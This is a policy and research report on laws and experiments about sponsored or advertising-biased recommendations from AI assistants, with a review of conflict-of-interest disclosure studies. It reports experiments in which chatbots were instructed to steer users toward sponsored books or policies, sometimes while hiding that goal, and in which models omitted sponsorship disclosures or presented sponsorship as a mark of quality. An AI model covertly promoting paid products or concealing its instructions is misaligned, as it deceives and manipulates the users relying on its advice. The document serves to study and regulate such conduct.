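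The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the standard applies to recommendations. Anyone who recommends a product should disclose a connection to the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it would affect how much they trust the recommendation. The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that people are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. An assistant that presents a sponsor's shoe as its own best pick seems to fit that definition, although the FTC wrote the Guides mainly with people and organisations in mind. Because the Guides are only guidance, the FTC would still have to prove that the answer broke Section 5.

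The closest precedent is a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its rankings objective and unbiased, but the FTC alleged that it had sold them to the highest bidder. According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), payment could raise a lender's star rating, move it up a table or get it onto the list. The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees and people close to them had written or made up 90 percent of its 126 reviews on Trustpilot, a review site.

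LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, and the FTC made the settlement final after public comment. The order prohibited the false claims of objectivity and required the company to disclose how payment influenced what the site showed, but it did not stop LendEDU from selling places in its rankings. A defence lawyer quoted by the marketing site OfferVault warned other websites that undisclosed payment for rankings or star ratings violates Section 5. Wu and colleagues cite the case as a reason an assistant that conceals sponsorship might break the law.

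LendEDU's claim to be objective exposed it to FTC action. If advertising revenue shaped the answers of ChatGPT or OpenEvidence, their owners' promises of independence would also be false. The FTC could act on those promises even without an AI-specific rule, but it would need evidence from inside the company.

Federal officials have otherwise mostly raised questions instead of making rules. FTC staff wrote in a 2023 post that people should know if an AI answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and several other AI companies about advertising in chatbots. Neither the post nor the letter legally requires companies to disclose anything.

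### The EU ban on hidden paid ranking

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A 2019 amendment added hidden advertising in search results to the list, according to an EU Monitor summary. The new point 11a bars businesses from providing search results without clearly disclosing any advertising, or any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, guidance from the Dutch consumer authority ACM, calls failing to disclose such payment misleading "under all circumstances". A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that the missing disclosure changed anyone's decision.

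The directive's definition of ranking should cover many assistants. The version consolidated in September (European Union, 2026) defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An assistant that names one shoe first, or names only one, gives that shoe prominence. An operator might argue that a chat is not a search. That argument is weak if the assistant searches the web or a shop's catalogue, but stronger if it answers from its training alone.

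Point 11a has two gaps. It protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't cover a doctor choosing a drug for a patient. The payment must also be specifically for a higher ranking. Under the preamble to the 2019 amendment, an increased commission counts if it leads to a higher ranking. An operator that charges every seller the same percentage falls outside the rule, because the commission doesn't raise any seller's ranking above another's.

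### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more detail about individual ads. In the Council of the EU's text, Article 26 requires online platforms to label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain why the user is seeing it. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommender systems use in their terms and conditions. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does, so it isn't clear that an AI assistant qualifies.

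On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to get such a classification, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million.

Commentators disagree about whether Article 26 now applies. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists it among ChatGPT's duties, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) had already described ad labelling as a duty of both platforms and search engines. But Articles 26 and 27 name only platforms. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is also partly a platform because it hosts custom versions of the assistant that users create. If they are right, both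 articles could apply at least to that part of the service.

The dispute matters less for basic labels, because the EU's older e-Commerce Directive already requires online services to make commercial messages recognisable and to identify the business behind them. But ChatGPT's users might lose the explanation of why they got a particular ad, which is a sensitive point because people consult the assistant about their health or debts. MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that after OpenAI launched ads in 31 European countries in late August, the EU lawmaker Sandro Gozi asked whether existing rules can prevent targeting based on such private information.

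Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) names search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) expects it to apply to OpenAI from January 2027. The company would then have to maintain a public, searchable archive of its ads that gives the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the targeting and the number of people reached. Each entry would have to stay up for a year after the ad last ran. The dates could help outsiders test whether ChatGPT's recommendations change when a seller's campaign begins. The Commission has enforced this duty before, fining the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failures in its ad archive.

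Designation also requires yearly independent audits and gives approved researchers a right to request internal data. They can use that right only to study "systemic risks", but the DSA's list of these includes harm to consumer protection and public health, which commercially biased recommendations could cause. Getting the data may be hard, as PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator received by the end of 2025. It is also unclear how far the designation covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Lorente and Gardhouse count those answers as search too, while Vermeulen and Lemoine treat the question as open.

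The Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with manipulative design and other online practices that harm consumers. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on assistants yet.

### Saying that it is AI, and saying who paid

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Most people who open ChatGPT already know this. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell them whether a company paid to have its product recommended.

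In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) contrast this with the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an ad to name its sponsor. Based on an experiment with a persuasive chatbot, they propose that providers also disclose a system's goals and instructions. For a travel assistant, that would include the sentence in the system prompt about favouring sponsors. They also want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could misreport its purpose.

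A US rule on health software does cover funding. The health department certifies the programs that clinics use to keep patient records. From January 2025, developers of certified programs that supply a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, had to let clinicians see certain facts about the tool, including who funded its technical development. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals that rely on this information will need to check whether the department has made the change final.

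Even at full strength, the rule does not cover most assistants, because it applies only to certified record software. A doctor who opens OpenEvidence in a browser is not using such software. The rule also requires disclosure of who paid to build a tool, but not of later advertising income. Practice Fusion sold its opioid alert in 2016 even though certification rules already required disclosure of who had funded the development of simpler alerts.

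### Rules that forbid the bias itself

Disclosure rules let a business sell a recommendation as long as it says so. US regulators took a stricter approach to airline reservation screens in 1984. Travel agents looked up flights on computer systems owned mostly by airlines, including American's Sabre, the largest, and United's Apollo. These systems listed their owners' flights first, even when a rival's flight suited the passenger better, and agents made most bookings from the first screen. Much like a doctor who uses an AI assistant today, the agents were busy professionals choosing on someone else's behalf from a list whose owner had a stake in the choice.

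The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, went beyond an on-screen notice and prohibited the systems from using an airline's identity to order flights in their main displays. The airlines that owned the systems could still rank flights by departure time, journey time or number of stops, provided that they applied the same criteria to every airline. They could therefore choose criteria that suited their own networks.

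The Department of Transportation took over the rules and let them expire in 2004. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and many travellers had begun to book online. In 2016 the department adopted a milder rule that prohibits only undisclosed bias towards particular airlines in flight displays. That rule might apply to a flight-booking assistant like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment, if a written reply counts as a display.

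A ban modelled on the 1984 airline rules would prohibit an assistant from considering who pays. Regulators could check compliance with a paired test that changes only the sponsoring airline. But the 1984 rules governed a sorting formula that officials could read, and there is no such formula for a preference that a model picked up in training.

Some existing bans apply to assistants. EU law forbids advertising prescription drugs to the public, so such an ad in ChatGPT would be illegal there even if labelled. In the US, it is a crime to pay for recommendations of drugs that federal health programmes cover. Prosecutors used that law against Practice Fusion, and telling doctors about the payment would not have made it legal. The EU AI Act also bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which persuading someone to buy overpriced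 shoes is unlikely to do.

### Three answers to the same runner

Disclosure law works best in cases like a runner asking an assistant for shoes and seeing a labelled ad for one brand below a neutral answer. Both the US and the EU require the operator to make the ad recognisable, and the EU will soon require OpenAI to archive it as well. These duties apply only to the ad, not to an answer that pushes products harder because the assistant's owner chose updates for their advertising revenue. Point 11a doesn't apply to that answer because no seller paid for a place in it, and Section 5 would help mainly if the owner had promised that revenue played no part.

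In another version, the system prompt tells the model to favour a sponsor, and the answer recommends that sponsor's shoe as the best choice. Section 5 and point 11a both require disclosure here, and LendEDU is a close precedent. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often failed to mention the sponsorship, so an operator that relies on the model to disclose it will repeatedly break the law. The operator's own software should attach the notice to the answer.

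Suppose nobody has paid the operator. The shoe's maker has published a page that praises the cushioning but omits that the sole wears out quickly, and the assistant repeats the praise. No disclosure rule covers this answer well, because the rules about money depend on a payment and the operator has received none.

Consumer law does apply to the maker. The FTC and EU regulators can act against false claims, invented reviews and sellers' pages presented as independent guides. But they have to find the page and its author, who may be abroad, and by then the assistant may have repeated the claims to thousands of people. A page that is true but one-sided is often lawful. Even an honest label on the page may not help, because the model can leave it out of its answer.

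A 2019 EU regulation, which the Commission proposed repealing in 2025, requires search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings. A similar statement from an assistant, saying that it prefers relevant and reliable pages, would not tell the runner that this advice came from the company selling the shoe. A rule that covered this case would have to require assistants to say when a recommendation rests mainly on the seller's own material. Software could identify such material fairly easily on a company's official website, but it would have much more trouble with a buying guide the company had published under another name.

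## Whether disclosure protects the person advised

An AI assistant can make every disclosure the law requires and still persuade a runner to buy the wrong shoe. Disclosure protects the runner directly only if they notice it, understand how the payment may affect the advice, and discount the advice by about the right amount. It can also protect a runner who ignores it, if the adviser turns down the money to avoid having to disclose it. Experiments with human advisers provide much stronger evidence that disclosure deters advisers than that it helps listeners.

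### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and got a written suggestion from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and so did some of their advisers. Other advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value. For one group of these conflicted advisers, a note in bold type under the suggestion told the guesser how the adviser was paid. Cain's dissertation gives the averages.

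| | Adviser earns more for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Listener's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure barely changed what the conflicted advisers privately believed, but with it they inflated their suggestions about twice as much. Listeners discounted the advice. Their average guess rose by only $1.33, a rise that could be chance, while the average suggestion rose by $4.00. But they couldn't know how much to subtract, and their average error grew by about $1.50. Their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a difference just short of statistical significance.

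The jars were an awkward test because most people underestimated them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a guess towards the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. This time, listeners discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than listeners whose advisers had not disclosed the conflict.

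Advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, or because they feel that a warning entitles them to mislead. Both explanations have some support. In follow-up studies for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), many advisers who changed their advice after disclosing made it more biased, though a smaller group toned it down for fear of sounding implausible. Participants also judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

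People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know where it came from. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting a number 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, but the warnings made no measurable difference to their estimates.

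Rejecting biased advice can also leave people worse off. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated the listeners' half of the coin experiment online, with photographs of jars and suggestions based on the original averages. People who got no advice were off by $11.65 on average, far more than the listeners in the original experiment. Robertson concludes that disclosure is more likely to help where the adviser knows little more than the client, because the client then loses little by ignoring the advice. That might be true of a runner who has owned ten pairs of shoes, but a patient choosing between two heart drugs would probably lose more.

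### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

A client may distrust advice and take it anyway. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, invited people in Pittsburgh to choose between two dice that carried different prizes. In a trial run, 98 percent had preferred die A. Some advisers could win a prize only if the other person chose die B, and most of them recommended it. When the advisers didn't disclose their interest, 53 percent of the people who got this bad advice followed it. When the advisers did disclose it, 81 percent followed the advice, although they trusted it less. These people said they wanted to help the adviser and felt uncomfortable refusing.

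*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a similar result on a ferry from Long Island. A man offered passengers who completed a survey either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. Eight percent took the ticket when he made no recommendation, 20 percent when he recommended it, and 42 percent when he added that he would earn a bonus.

This pressure depends on the adviser being present. When the dice players learned of the conflict from a third party, 52 percent followed the bad advice, compared with 84 percent when the adviser told them. In another version, the share fell from 88 to 50 percent when players could change their minds after the adviser had left. Few people would feel rude turning down a chatbot, so a label in an assistant's interface probably avoids most of this problem. But none of these experiments used a machine as the adviser, and some people treat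 chatbots as company.

A disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive by suggesting expertise. Sah and colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations about early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation give similar results. Among patients whose surgeon had admitted a bias towards surgery, 71 percent chose surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others. Surgeons who make that admission may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The gap was much smaller in a randomised test with an actor playing the surgeon, where 74 percent of the men who heard the admission chose surgery, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. The men who heard it also had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise.

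### When advisers avoid the conflict

The advisers in the coin and dice experiments could not refuse their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse one. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in and advised someone who could see only a corner of it. In the first experiment, every adviser gained from an overestimate, and disclosure backfired as before. The advice was about 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it.

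In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the person advised gave an accurate estimate and $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent accepted the conflict of interest by choosing the $10 option, compared with 33 percent when they knew the other person would learn of their choice. Disclosure also helped the people advised, 35 percent of whom gave an accurate estimate, compared with 14 percent without it. In a third experiment, with university alumni, mandatory disclosure cut acceptance of the conflict from 39 to 16 percent. Voluntary disclosure worked almost as well, with 23 percent accepting, but the people advised always learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

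In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict of interest earned only about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it. A company that depends on advertising would give up most of its income by refusing, so a label is unlikely to make it stop advertising. It might still drop a practice it would be embarrassed to describe, such as an instruction to favour sponsors, and keep its separate ads. Perplexity retreated from advertising because it feared losing users' trust, which suggests that reputation can matter to an assistant's owner too.

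Some experiments have found that disclosure improves advice even when the conflict is unavoidable. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists three. In two of them, according to Loewenstein and colleagues, listeners could punish biased advisers or had many rounds to learn from the results. Neither condition is common outside a laboratory. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Competition may provide some of the same benefit without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports a repeat of the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

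### Whether publishing payments changed prescribing

Several US states required drug companies to report their payments to doctors before the national database existed. *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012) compared two of them, Maine and West Virginia, with similar states that had no such law. It found that the laws had negligible to small effects on switching from branded to generic cholesterol drugs and antidepressants. But neither state published the payments under doctors' names, so the study was a weak test of public disclosure.

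A stronger disclosure law took effect in Massachusetts in 2009. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *“Let the Sunshine In”*, used insurance claims to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line. Prescriptions fell for all three groups of drugs they examined: cholesterol drugs, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Chao and Larkin (2022) studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* and found that doctors began prescribing fewer branded drugs before the state released any payment data. Patients could not have caused that change, so the doctors or the companies must have changed their behaviour in anticipation.

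The Massachusetts law also restricted gifts and meals, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from disclosure. These studies of state laws also don't show what effect the national database has had. It covers every state at once, so there is no obvious group of unaffected doctors for comparison.

Patients make little use of databases that list companies' payments to doctors. Sah cites a study in which only 8 percent of participants managed to find their own doctor on one such website. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain warn that patients may misread a drug company's payment as a sign that the doctor is an expert on its drugs.

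Doctors don't reliably discount research with disclosed conflicts of interest either. Robertson cites a randomised trial by Silverman and colleagues in which disclosing the researchers' conflicts of interest made no significant difference to whether doctors said they would prescribe a new drug. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, doctors did become less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had funded its trial. But they marked down rigorous trials as well as sloppy ones, so the disclosure didn't improve their judgment of the evidence.

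### Early evidence from ads inside chatbot replies

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues tested disclosure in a chatbot well before advertising came to ChatGPT. They built the chatbot on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to work product mentions into its replies, and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

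About half of the third group did not notice the link, and only three or four of the 58 clicked it. Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, particularly from GPT-4o. Many noticed product names but took them for ordinary suggestions. Once they knew about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. Some typed questions about the ads into the chat, which suggests an explanation should be available there as well as behind a link. Each group had only about 30 people per model, and the study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

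### The book-shopping experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments (the researchers published their hypotheses and methods beforehand). In them, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235b). The software randomly marked one in five of the books it showed them as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

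| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

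Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and these scores are then averaged. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. The instruction to persuade had a larger effect, which did not differ significantly between the five models.

The warning told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the products, and the labels showed which ones. Together they lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of about 12.5 points. Even a 12.5-point reduction would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is weakened because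 Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one in February, with different participants.

Most people failed to identify the sponsored books because they noticed nothing unusual. Only 22.3 percent of those who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books. The chatbot that hid its purpose led fewer people to choose sponsored books than the openly enthusiastic one, but still far more than placement alone did, and hardly anyone detected the promotion.

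#### Why the label did so little

Disclosure made the advisers with coin jars exaggerate more, but not the models. The models' descriptions were nearly the same with and without the labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. The surgeons' admission of bias had a similar effect on patients.

The models' methods of persuasion may explain the rest. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also described the other books flatly or with caveats. This predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did, but the models chose their own tactics, so the finding is only a correlation. A "Sponsored" label warns readers about the book that carries it, but not that the lukewarm description of the book next to it is part of the same sales pitch.

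Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots really convinced people. That may be too strong, since most people took one dollar over a book worth about $7 and so can't have wanted it much. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. It fell just as far among people who had seen the labels all along, so they learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

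Participants were choosing a free book, which limits how far the results apply to a mattress or a drug. Buyers may take more care with their own money and may learn over repeated visits. On the other hand, a real sponsor could choose which customers to target. One of the researchers had a grant from eBay, which did not fund the experiments.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A more specific disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

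Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone remembered the label, but it failed, probably because it gave them no new information. At least 98 percent of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot could not adapt to the disclosures because its software had no information about which one a person had seen.

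The experiment concerned policy issues rather than purchases, so the result may not carry over to products such as shoes or drugs. People often have policy views they can defend, but a shopper may know nothing about the products. Because the instructions were presented together, it is also unclear whether the chatbot's goal, its method or the order to conceal it made the difference. The order to conceal may well have been the most alarming part, and an honest operator's disclosure would not contain such an order. People may also stop reading disclosures after seeing many of them.

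Disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, but this does not show that people discounted its arguments by the right amount. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts, and a person who learned something true had reason to change position. Disclosure may also deter whoever runs the chatbot. People who had read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company that expects this reaction has a reason not to write such instructions.

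### Which notices are worth giving

The results suggest telling users what the assistant has been instructed to do and who gains from it. "This assistant has been told to recommend Brand X, which pays for each sale" gives users more information than "Sponsored" or "AI-generated". The notice should appear before the conversation, as the instructions did in the UK experiment, because people find it hard to disregard advice once they have heard it. The operator's software should display the notice, since a model may present the sponsorship as a reason to trust the product. When the decision can wait, users should also have time to think it over away from the assistant.

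A notice helps more if users can compare the advice with something else. Robertson found that disclosure improved people's guesses when they could also get unbiased advice. Loewenstein and colleagues are more cautious. In their own work, a second opinion helped only if people got both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. An assistant could easily meet the first two conditions by generating its answer again without the sponsor's instruction and showing the two side by side. But the bias won't be clear if both answers recommend decent products, and nobody seems to have tested the idea.

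### Why auditors can do more with the same facts

Users can't discount by the right amount without knowing how much the payment changes the answers. Take p₁ and p₀ from the paired test, the shares of answers that recommend a product with and without the influence. If the influence only ever adds recommendations, then:

share of recommendations due to the influence = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the Mount Sinai experiment, the share of recommendations for the advertised drugs that the advertisements caused was (47.6 − 35) / 47.6, or about 26 percent. A doctor who received one of those recommendations should have assumed a roughly one in four chance that the advertisement caused it. But the effect differed greatly between models, and all of them could have carried the same label. The doctor can't learn from a label how much advertisements affect a particular model unless somebody has measured it.

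An auditor who has the system prompt, the contracts and a way to switch off the sponsor's instruction can measure how that instruction affects recommendations by running the same queries with and without it. An audit also covers every user, including the many who would never notice a label. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour, along with separating recommendations from commercial goals.

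Patients rarely use the records of payments to doctors, but researchers have used them to expose undeclared payments to guideline authors and breaches of the US cancer network's payment limits. No experiment has compared disclosure to auditors with disclosure to users for an AI assistant, so the argument that disclosure works better with an expert audience rests on cases like these.

Auditors may depend on the operator for their fees or their information, as Practice Fusion's overseer did, and an operator has less to fear from the public if it knows that only auditors will see its instructions. Publishing the measured effect of sponsorship would partly address these problems. If a notice disclosed that sponsorship had raised a shoe's share of recommendations from 30 to 45 percent, the runner would have a basis for discounting the recommendation, and the figure could embarrass the operator.
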